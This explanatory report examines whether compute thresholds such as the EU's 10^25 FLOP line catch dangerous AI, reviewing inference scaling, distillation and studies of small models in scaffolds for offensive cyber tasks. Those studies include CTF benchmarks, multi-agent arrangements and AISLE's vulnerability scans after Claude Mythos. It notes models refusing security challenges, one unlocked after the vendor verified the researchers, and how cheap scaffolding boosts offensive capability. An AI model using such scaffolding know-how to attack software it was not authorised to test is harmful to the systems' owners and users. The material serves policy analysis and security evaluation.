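A tenfold saving in training compute required about 14 times as many tokens at inference, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders, a factor of 25, but his own token counts don't support that. The token ratio also overstates the extra computation, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as in the usual recipe for getting the lowest loss from a given budget, the smaller model needs about a third as many operations per token and would use only about four and a half times as much inference compute. Because the comparison is between different models, differences in their data or release dates may account for part of the gap.

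If the 14-to-1 ratio held over three tenfold increases in training compute, a model trained with 10^24 operations would need about 3,000 times more tokens to match one trained with 10^27. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore fairly cautious, but his example is vulnerable because the ratio may not hold over that range.

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period he examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise describes the trade between training and inference compute as working within a limited span, often a few factors of ten. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, describe a pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of the same size takes ten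 times as much compute as the one before.

The extent to which inference compute can replace training compute depends heavily on the task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference compute can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, after which most abilities level off. In mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers, they put the limit at a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute, which replaces a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

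A small model may lack the ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out together and differed about ninefold in training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two settings per model, but they suggest that on the hardest tasks, inference compute is a poorer substitute for training compute.

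His results cover one run per question and leave out repeated attempts with a filter for the correct ones, which scaffolds often provide. The levelling-off is therefore least informative about tasks where answers are easy to check, including much of offensive security. Developers are also raising the limit, and on most of his tests the number of tokens at which models reached their best score has grown.

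Inference can also produce training data. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. DeepMind used a search through possible moves to strengthen the network's play, trained the network to predict the moves it chose with the search, and repeated the process. Within 36 hours the program surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even without the search.

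If this process worked for language models, the next model in each round would start with abilities that had previously required a lot of inference compute. The EU would count that inference as part of training, so the loophole would be smaller than when users run the inference. But the AI Act's duties apply only when a company puts the model on the market, and a developer could complete many rounds before then. Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with the full process on language models. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a benchmark at a given level of performance had fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. That makes the training data cheaper to generate, but doesn't show that the process works.

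### Better algorithms and smaller models

Better algorithms can produce gains without a stronger model to copy or longer inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At those rates, performance that once took 10^25 operations would take 10^24 after 1.3 to 3.3 years.

A regulator counting operations cannot detect this improvement, because the better model has a smaller total. If only algorithms were changing, the regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI argues that this is insufficient because nobody has a reliable conversion rate for the other changes (reasoning training, distillation and synthetic data) or knows how they interact.

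In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, collected results for more than 5,000 open models and averaged their scores on six general benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% fell by a factor of about ten in a year. Puri calls models with fewer than 30 billion parameters "low-compute". A model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

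He then estimated the computation needed to run harmful campaigns with such models. He based the size of the campaigns on past cases, including a disinformation campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote. He divided each campaign into text, image and audio tasks, measured those tasks on an older NVIDIA chip, and varied details such as the length of a post or the resolution of an image. That one chip, or a high-end Apple desktop chip, could handle most of the resulting range. Ten of the NVIDIA chips, costing thousands of dollars second-hand, would have been enough for the highest estimates for every campaign.

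Puri measured whether someone could afford to generate the material but did not test whether it would deceive anyone. He concedes that researchers have not fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. He cites some direct evidence for persuasion, from an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. For targeted phishing, he relies partly on results from Claude 3.5, a larger commercial model, and argues that small models have since overtaken it in a public ranking based on users' preferences. That ranking is weak evidence that they write phishing messages as effective as Claude 3.5's.

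The campaigns also involve fraud, fake images and propaganda rather than the biological weapons and attacks on computer systems that lawmakers had in mind. Voice scams depend on volume rather than the long series of correct technical decisions needed to break into a protected network. The study is good evidence that a compute threshold does little about common forms of AI-assisted fraud, but much weaker evidence about whether a small model can find and exploit a software flaw.

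Puri considered whether governments could restrict computing power further. He measured five ordinary workloads, including protein research and speech transcription for call centres, and each needed more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop legitimate work first.

### How far below the threshold

Defenders of thresholds can reply that many of these methods depend on an existing powerful model. A distilled model gets its abilities from a teacher model, and if the teacher was above the threshold, a regulator had a chance to test those abilities before they spread.

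That may leave little time, because according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier abilities should become widely available in less than a year, on models that people can run on a personal computer. The model being distilled may also be below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold of 10^25, while its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. Both R1 and the students distilled from it were therefore below the threshold, although R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. The threshold would have given a regulator reason to examine o1 but not R1.

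Cost limits the inference route in particular, because a developer pays for training once, but someone pays for inference every time the model runs. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that avoiding the threshold this way might cost a company more than complying with it. Ord calculates that if each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks, which also limits how quickly a new ability could do widespread harm.

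High inference costs constrain an attacker with one target much less than a company with millions of customers. Ord notes that someone who needs only a few answers, for example about acquiring a chemical weapon, could afford to spend heavily on each. In response to Ord's broader argument about cost, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability drops rapidly, so an attack that is too expensive one year may be affordable soon afterward.

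Heim and Koessler's view that small models are unlikely to catch up with the leaders also has some support. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that laboratories with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably cannot close the gap through efficiency, because their rivals benefit from most of the same improvements.

Outsiders can no longer check very well how compute relates to capability. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, but for most closed models Ruiloba Portilla had to use estimates uncertain enough to affect his ratio. In late November 2026, the recent work listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covered data centres, chip sales and company spending, but included no training-compute estimate for a closed model released that year. Without such estimates, outsiders cannot tell whether the training compute of leading models began growing again in 2026, as Epoch AI predicted, or how far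 above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP it is.

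## What scaffolds do for offensive cyber agents, 2023 to 2026

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing a scaffold's effect with that of more training, called the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to improve it as much as the scaffold does.

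### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

The calculation starts with a model trained with compute C. An evaluator measures the model's score on a test with and without the scaffold or other enhancement. The evaluator then estimates C′, the training compute a similar model would need to reach the higher score unaided, and divides C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools were worth more than a twentyfold increase in training compute. On question answering, Toolformer beat a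 model that had taken only 7 times as much compute, which supports an equivalent increase of more than sevenfold.

The method assumes that both models made the best use of their training compute. If GPT-3 did not, a better-trained model could have matched Toolformer with less compute, and the true gain would be smaller. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They estimated gains above a factor of 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and above 20 for some, much the same range that Heim and Koessler cited in 2024. They had only one estimate for agents, the category closest to a modern cyber scaffold. An agent called LATS gained more than a factor of 10 on a programming test, but each answer cost about 80 times as much to produce.

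A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model equal to one with 20 times the training compute, because a calculator improves only arithmetic, while more training tends to improve everything. A regulator therefore couldn't multiply a model's compute by its scaffold's gain and compare the product with a legal threshold. For many cyber tasks, the gain is undefined. If the answer is on a server that the model has to query, a bare model couldn't find it however much it was trained, so C′ does not exist. Success rates are more informative for such tasks.

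### One model in different scaffolds

Many tests of offensive agents come from capture-the-flag competitions. The organisers hide a short string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or an encrypted file, and competitors solve the challenge by submitting it. A scaffold that makes repeated attempts needs a reliable way to check whether one has succeeded, and the flag provides it.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much someone could improve such an agent on a small budget. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model whose 32 billion parameters almost certainly put it below the EU threshold. They tested it on 36 challenges from PicoCTF, a competition for high-school students. In a standard scaffold that allowed 20 rounds of commands, the model solved 58% of them on a single attempt.

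The researchers then compared five ways of using eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36. They repeated failed challenges, allowed more rounds, had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, had it redesign the scaffold's workflow, and fine-tuned it on its own successful runs. Having the model rewrite its instructions worked best, with a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline, which means it solved more than 81% of the challenges (0.58 × 1.4).

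Much of this gain comes from trying again. If attempts were independent, two would be enough to raise 58% to 82%. In practice, failures cluster on the harder challenges, and Wei and colleagues found diminishing returns from both extra attempts and extra rounds. With more rounds, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

Repeated attempts also require a target that the agent can reset. An attacker can try any number of times on a copy of a program on their own machine, but a live network may lock an account or alert its owners after a few failures. To attack a live network, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand by collecting practice problems and testing new versions on them. That used far more of the budget, so the 40% gain applies to resettable targets.

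Eight hours at the chip's peak speed is about 2.8 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/300,000 of the EU threshold, and only the part spent on fine-tuning would count toward the threshold.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared five ways of organising agents. The targets were ten small web services and ten small compiled programs, each built with one deliberate flaw. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) worked on every target in every arrangement, once with the source code and once without, for 600 runs in total. Every run had the same tools and budget. A finding counted as confirmed only if the agent named the right type of flaw and a checking program that used no AI verified that the flaw could be exploited.

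| Arrangement | How it works | Confirmed | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent lists suspected flaws and tests them in order | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Independent agents | Three agents do the same separately, and the scaffold keeps the best result | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Voting agents | Three agents each nominate one flaw, and the scaffold tests the winner and one runner-up | 45.8% | $0.212 |
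| Central planner | A planner ranks the suspected flaws, and a specialist tests only the first | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Two branches | A planner and a second agent each get one candidate tested | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The best arrangement, three agents that never communicated, was also one of the simplest. The central planner did worst, probably because it committed to its first guess in each run. Adding agents did not reliably improve results, and the single agent was the cheapest and fastest of the five arrangements.

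Even the independent agents mostly failed on the same targets. Using three instead of one raised the success rate from 50.8% to 64.2%, but it would have reached 88% if their failures had been unrelated. The extra agents added 20 percentage points when the source code was hidden and about 7 when it was visible.

The arrangement of the agents made a difference of 27.5 points, while the three models were within 4.5 points of each other, from 47.5% to 52.0%. All three models were large and of similar ability, so this result does not establish that scaffolds matter more than models. Access to source code had a larger effect than the arrangement. The agents confirmed 67.0% of the flaws with it and 32.7% without it. The targets were only 15 to 44 lines long, and David and Gervais do not claim that their ranking would hold on real software.

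### Different models in one scaffold

Cybench is a harder and more widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, taken from four competitions and covering cryptography, web security, forensics and other fields. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran a 39-challenge version in July 2026 and gave every model the same plain scaffold, a loop with a command line, a Python interpreter and automatic summaries when the context filled up. Each model tried each challenge in three separate runs, usually with a spending limit of $2.10 per run.

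Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% and GLM 4.7 Flash, a much cheaper model, solved 25.6%, a difference of almost 70 points with the same scaffold. The difference in the April study was 4.5 points, which shows how much the apparent importance of the model depends on which models a study includes.

Some weaker models compensated by making more tool calls. The open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges but averaged 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. It still cost only $1.45 per solved challenge, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5. To see what the larger budget had contributed, Kassianik and colleagues recounted the finished runs, including only successes that had cost less than $0.80. DeepSeek's score fell to 76.1%. GPT-5.5 lost less than three points because it had solved nearly everything cheaply.

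Refusals complicate the ranking. DeepSeek v4 Flash never refused, but Claude Fable 5 refused every challenge and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and scored 9.4%, then reached 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Other conditions may have changed between the two tests, but the low scores are poor measures of what either model could do.

Cybench is also public, so models may have seen solutions during training. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this only on their second test, in which the model investigates a simulated intrusion as a defender. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points on that test with tools, and 50.0% when given only the questions, without tools or evidence. Memory of the published answers could explain much of that 50%. Because they did not run the same check on Cybench, how much memory contributes to high scores there is unknown.

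### Specialised training

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effect must be measured separately from the scaffold's. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a model and its specialised version in the same scaffold. Alias Robotics, the Spanish security company where Mayoral-Vilches works, built the specialised version, alias3-micro, from the open model Qwen3.5-4B. alias3-micro, which has about 4 billion parameters, solved 36 of 171 Cybench subtasks (21.1%), while Qwen3.5-4B solved 7.6%.

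The extra training was a form of distillation. The small model wrote its own responses to security tasks, a larger open model rated each possible next word, and training moved the small model's choices toward the larger one's. This took about 222 hours on workstation chips, or 314 with the discarded runs. The paper puts the cost at $220 to $630. The first and much larger phase covered 1.1 billion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 2.6 × 10^19 operations (6 × 4 billion parameters × 1.1 billion tokens), not counting generating and rating the responses. No compute threshold would distinguish the two models.

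A 21.1% success rate on subtasks is very different from a 21.1% success rate on attacks. Each challenge is split into a series of questions, and the model is given the answer to each one before the next, so an early failure doesn't stop it. But the model had only one attempt, at most five steps and no extended reasoning. Mayoral-Vilches chose these limits because the strongest models now solve over 80% of whole challenges when they have three attempts and hundreds of steps, which leaves little to distinguish them.

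Larger models still did much better on the subtasks. The company's 30-billion-parameter model solved 40.9%, and its 800-billion-parameter model 56.1%. Mistral Large 4, with a trillion parameters, solved 54.4%. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 29.2%. That score is doubtful as a measure of its ability, because the older Opus 4.8 solved about three quarters of whole challenges in the July study. The five-step limit, the required answer format or refusals might each explain the low score.

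The format certainly mattered for one model. Kolibri-1, which has 78 billion parameters, got 4 subtasks right when the scaffold accepted the first text that looked like an answer, and 9 when the scaffold read the last line of the same transcripts instead.

Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning their 32-billion-parameter model on only 33 of its own successful runs improved its performance on challenges it had not seen. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so the part of the scaffold that gives it several attempts became less useful.

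IBM designed its CyberPal 2.0 models, which have 4 to 20 billion parameters, for defenders. They beat some well-known larger models on tests of knowing and classifying threats, but a model could do very well on these tests without being able to break into anything. Levi, Ohayon and colleagues trained the models on security questions with worked reasoning, most of which a larger open model had rewritten and expanded (*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, 2026). On matching vulnerability reports to the underlying type of weakness, the 20-billion-parameter version came first and the 4-billion-parameter version second, ahead of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Sec-Gemini. Another of the main tests was multiple choice.

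*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a plain-English request into the exact command for a security tool, a skill between knowledge and action. It has 5,000 requests covering 1,642 tools. In one condition, the model sees only the request. In another, it also sees documentation for 20 candidate tools, always including the correct one.

This design separates the effects of training and documentation on RedSage, an 8-billion-parameter security model. The original model wrote 19.7% of the commands correctly from the request alone. Further training on similar examples raised this to 32.2%, close to the 33.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. Giving the original model the documentation raised its score to 67.2%, and combining the documentation with the training raised it to 69.4%. On this task, information that a scaffold could look up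 improved accuracy by almost four times as much as specialised training did, and training added only 2.2 percentage points when the model already had that information.

### Small and large models, bare and scaffolded

A strong claim about scaffolds is that they matter more than the model, so a small model in a good scaffold can match a large one. Testing this requires running a small model and a large model on the same tasks, each with and without the scaffold. If the small model isn't tested without the scaffold, readers can't tell how much the scaffold contributed. Failing to test the large model with the scaffold is a more serious omission, because anyone who can build a scaffold for a small model can usually put a large one in it too.

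The studies fill these cells very unevenly. Each row below comes from a different test, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Small, bare | Small, scaffolded | Large, bare | Large, scaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | – | 58% to over 81% | – | – |
| David and Gervais | – | – | – | 36.7% to 64.2% |
| Kassianik and colleagues | – | 25.6% (GLM 4.7 Flash) | – | 94.1% (GPT-5.5) |
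| Mayoral-Vilches | – | 7.6%, or 21.1% after training | – | 29.2% to 56.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 20.9% (Qwen3, 8B) | 80.9% with documentation | 33.0% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 84.5% with documentation |

The July study ranks models by price and performance rather than size, so GLM 4.7 Flash is only a stand-in for a small model. The columns are empty partly because the tasks require exploring a server, which a bare model cannot do. A test without tools would mostly measure guessing or memory.

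Only *KaliBench* tests small and large models both with and without the scaffold, in this case documentation, and its results favour the small model more than those of the other studies. Giving both models documentation cut DeepSeek-V3.2's lead over the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 12 points to under 4. It also moved Qwen3 from 20 points behind GLM-5.2, the largest open model tested at 753 billion parameters, to 6 points ahead. Qwen3 with documentation scored 80.9%, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

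But looking up documentation is only a small part of what a scaffold does. The models wrote one command each and never ran it, so early errors could not accumulate over a long sequence of decisions. The correct tool was always among the 20 candidates, whereas a real search might miss it. The scoring also required an exact match, so a model without the list lost the point if it picked a different tool that would also have worked. These conditions make the documentation look more valuable than it would be in an actual attack.

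On the multi-step tasks, large models with scaffolds remained well ahead of small models with scaffolds. The results so far support the claim that a small model with a scaffold can outperform a large model without one, but they don't show that scaffolds remove the large model's advantage when both models have them.

Even the weaker claim may be a problem for a compute threshold meant to catch every system above a fixed level of danger, since a small model with scaffolding could reach that level while staying below the threshold. These tests can't establish where that level is. PicoCTF challenges are puzzles for teenagers, and even Cybench presents one contained problem at a time, unlike the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, which test complete attacks.

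DeepSeek-V3.2, the large model in the only complete comparison, has 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI estimated that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations. If training V3.2 took a similar amount, it was also below the EU threshold.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

The July study suggests that a capable model can do well with a simple scaffold. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Cybench in a plain loop with two general-purpose tools and no planner, team of agents or specialised software. In the April study, a single agent beat two of the four more elaborate arrangements and almost matched a third. David and Gervais also cite research outside security. Xu and colleagues found that a strong single agent could match many teams made up of copies of one model, and Tran and Kiela found that some advantages of teams disappeared when single agents and teams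 could use the same number of reasoning tokens.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements worked only once models were large enough, and that asking a model to reason step by step usually helped bigger models more. In the July study, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19 points when allowed to spend more than $0.80 per run, nearly twice DeepSeek v4 Flash's gain. GPT-5.5's small gain is weak evidence that it needed less help, because it had so few challenges left to solve.

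These findings are consistent if scaffolds help in two different ways. Supplying knowledge helps better models less because they already have more of it. In *KaliBench*, documentation raised the small Qwen3's score by 60 points, DeepSeek-V3.2's by 52 and GLM-5.2's by 34. Scaffolds can also give a model more time and more chances to recover from mistakes, which a better model may use more productively. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which ran successive generations of a model in both a simple scaffold and an elaborate one.

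If plain loops become sufficient, testing a model for dangerous abilities would be easier, since the result would depend less on the evaluator's skill at building scaffolds. Attackers would also need less of that skill. More of the danger would then come from the model itself, so rules that classify models would be more likely to cover it.

### A test with banking rules

The scaffold can also change whether a model follows rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models in a simulated bank with 11 groups of rules based on EU law, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 runs. The score depended on both what the agent did and what it told the customer, so wrongly refusing a permitted request also counted as a failure.

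Averaged over the models, the scaffolds handled between 87.3% and 92.1% of cases correctly. The difference was much larger for one version of Qwen. It handled 93.6% correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, the best result of the four models in that scaffold. When it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them all in its prompt, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst result of the four in that scaffold. For one of the DeepSeek models, the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference.

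The evidence that models respond differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and other research is mixed. Huyut cites a study of six models by Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. The bank's models were also of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off. Still, the Qwen result is a reason not to assume that a model certified in one scaffold will behave the same way in another.

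The reviewer reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without causing more wrongful refusals. On the 14-day withdrawal rule, the agents were right in 66.7% of cases with or without the reviewer. They often miscounted the days, and the reviewer, which was the same model, probably did too.

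## April 2026: small models and the Claude Mythos vulnerabilities

In April 2026, the argument about small models in good scaffolds moved from practice challenges to flaws in real software. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Within two days, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Mythos had found. If small models could do everything Mythos did, a compute threshold would miss much of the danger that worried Anthropic.

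### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

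Anthropic provided Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could fix flaws in their software before models like Mythos became common. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

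*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the scaffold Anthropic used. Mythos first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate agents then examined the files, starting with the highest rated. Each agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions and wrote a report if it found something. A final Mythos agent judged whether the reported flaws were real and important, and human experts checked the most severe ones before Anthropic told the software's maintainers.

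A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Mythos's results came from a strong model in a fairly simple scaffold with a large budget, and the announcement couldn't show how much each contributed.

### AISLE's first test

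AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that a company's advantage in this work comes from "the system, not the model". He tested Anthropic's best-known example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Mythos had found it and written an attack that took complete control of a machine over the network.

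Fort extracted the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained the flaw, explained how the rest of the program used it, and asked eight models to assess its security. Each model answered in a single call without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. In the same kind of test, only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe.

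A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the fixed version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with six models, running each three times on the flawed version and three times on the fixed one. All six found the flaw in the flawed version every time, but five also raised false alarms on the fixed version, in 12 of the 18 runs.

| Model | Active parameters | False alarms on the fixed FreeBSD code | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
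|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 3 of 3 | C |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | – | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 1 of 3 | F |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 3 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | not given | 3 of 3 | A− |
| Codestral 2508 | not given | 2 of 3 | D |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not given | – | C+ |

The perfect detection score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that called every function dangerous would also have scored eight out of eight. GPT-OSS-20b, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 called both versions of this function dangerous. Only GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart every time.

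GPT-OSS-120b did badly on another of Fort's tests, a short piece of web code that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly judged the code safe, while several much more expensive models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. Fort concluded that no ranking of models is stable across security tasks. His results support this conclusion for small, isolated questions like these.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

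In the follow-up test, the models cleared the safe code in only a third of the runs. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which has a flaw, and a model always detects the flaw but has only a one-third chance of clearing each safe function.

false alarms = 999 × 2/3 = 666

Someone would have to read 667 reports to find one real flaw. A check that let through only 1% of the false alarms would leave about seven, or about eight reports to read if it also kept the real flaw.

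The one-third figure comes from a single function that closely resembles a known flaw, and ordinary code might produce fewer false alarms. But even a 10% false-alarm rate would give about 100 false alarms per 1,000 functions, and an operating system has far more functions than that.

The simplest check is to ask the model again. If each review independently had a one-third chance of clearing safe code, it would take 12 reviews to bring the chance of flagging that code every time below 1%, since (2/3)^12 ≈ 0.8%. But a reviewer that recognised the real flaw 95% of the time would flag it in all 12 reviews only 54% of the time. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because GPT-OSS-20b made the same mistake in all three of its runs.

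Running the program is a much better check. Many of the flaws in this dispute corrupt a program's memory, which standard tools can detect. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and tested this way, and all 112 were real. But this check needs an input that triggers the flaw, and producing one takes skill. A weak model may suspect a flaw but be unable to produce that input, leaving the scaffold with nothing to run.

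Mythos's reports need checking too. Human experts rated the severity of 198 of them, and 89% of their ratings matched the model's exactly. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this figure leaves out the rate of false alarms before any filtering. Companies that tried Mythos and similar models got the best results when experienced researchers validated the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

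### Scanning the FreeBSD kernel

In the second test in *System Over Model*, Fort stopped choosing which code to show the models. He built a scanner that goes through every file in a program. For each file, a model first writes a short security briefing, then a second call uses the briefing to search the file for flaws. The scanner reviews each finding in several rounds, in which the model can search the rest of the program for evidence, and a last call decides whether to keep the finding. The scanner never runs the code, so every check relies on a model's judgment.

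Fort ran it with GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, on about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan took ten hours. The API charges for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs totaled less than $100.

Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner's own reviews. Fort sorted them by confidence and used coding assistants to help review the top 30 to 40. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. When Fort wrote, FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, a 26-year-old memory bug of uncertain severity.

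So cheap models did the broad search but not all of the checking. Fort doesn't name the models behind the coding assistants, though such tools usually run on large commercial ones. His account of the $100 doesn't mention the assistants or his staff's time. The reviewers looked at only the highest-ranked findings, so the share of false alarms among the rest is unknown. Anthropic spent about 200 times as much on OpenBSD, but its agents ran the software to test suspected vulnerabilities.

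Fort also tried six models in the scanner on four known targets: the file with the original FreeBSD flaw, the same file after the fix, the file with the 26-year-old bug, and a flaw that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, an encryption library.

| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Fixed version | 26-year-old bug | OpenSSL flaw | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 12 of 12 |
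| GPT-OSS-120b | 3/3 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 2/3 | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7 of 12 |

GPT-5.4, the most expensive model and presumably the largest, was the only one to get every run right. It beat GPT-OSS-120b by one run, which could be chance. The comparison within OpenAI's family shows more clearly that the model mattered as well as the system around it, since the nano, mini and full versions scored 8, 9 and 12 in the same scaffold.

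The scaffold did seem to reduce false alarms. GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the fixed FreeBSD function as vulnerable in all three runs without the scaffold and in none inside the scanner. However, Fort counted a run on the fixed version as correct if the scanner reported nothing related to the original flaw, so the scanner could still have raised other false alarms in the same file.

The targets also favoured small models. GPT-5.4-nano had originally discovered the 26-year-old bug. Fort chose the OpenSSL flaw because, of the 15 that AISLE had found in that library, it was the one the scanner detected most reliably. He says the scanner would probably miss most of the others.

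### Where these models fall relative to 10^25

Fort gives active parameter counts for five of the eight models in the first test. Dividing 10^25 operations by six times a model's active parameter count gives the number of training tokens it would need to reach the EU threshold. GPT-OSS-20b would need about 463 trillion and GPT-OSS-120b about 327 trillion. Both figures are more than 20 times the 15 trillion tokens in the worked example at the start, so both models are almost certainly below the threshold.

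The margin is smaller for the other three. Gemma 4 31B would reach 10^25 FLOP if trained on about 54 trillion tokens, Qwen3 32B on 52 trillion and DeepSeek R1 on 45 trillion. They are probably below the threshold as well, and Epoch AI's estimate for R1 supports this. This method doesn't work for Kimi K2, Codestral or Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite without their active parameter counts.

Fort gives no size for GPT-5.4-nano, the model that scanned the FreeBSD kernel, so it can't be placed relative to 10^25 FLOP either. But GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b both detected the 26-year-old bug in every run when the scanner examined the file containing it. This suggests that a scan of the whole kernel with either model would have had a good chance of finding the bug. A system built on a model far below 10^25 FLOP can therefore find at least some previously unknown flaws in important software.

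### Isolated code and leading prompts

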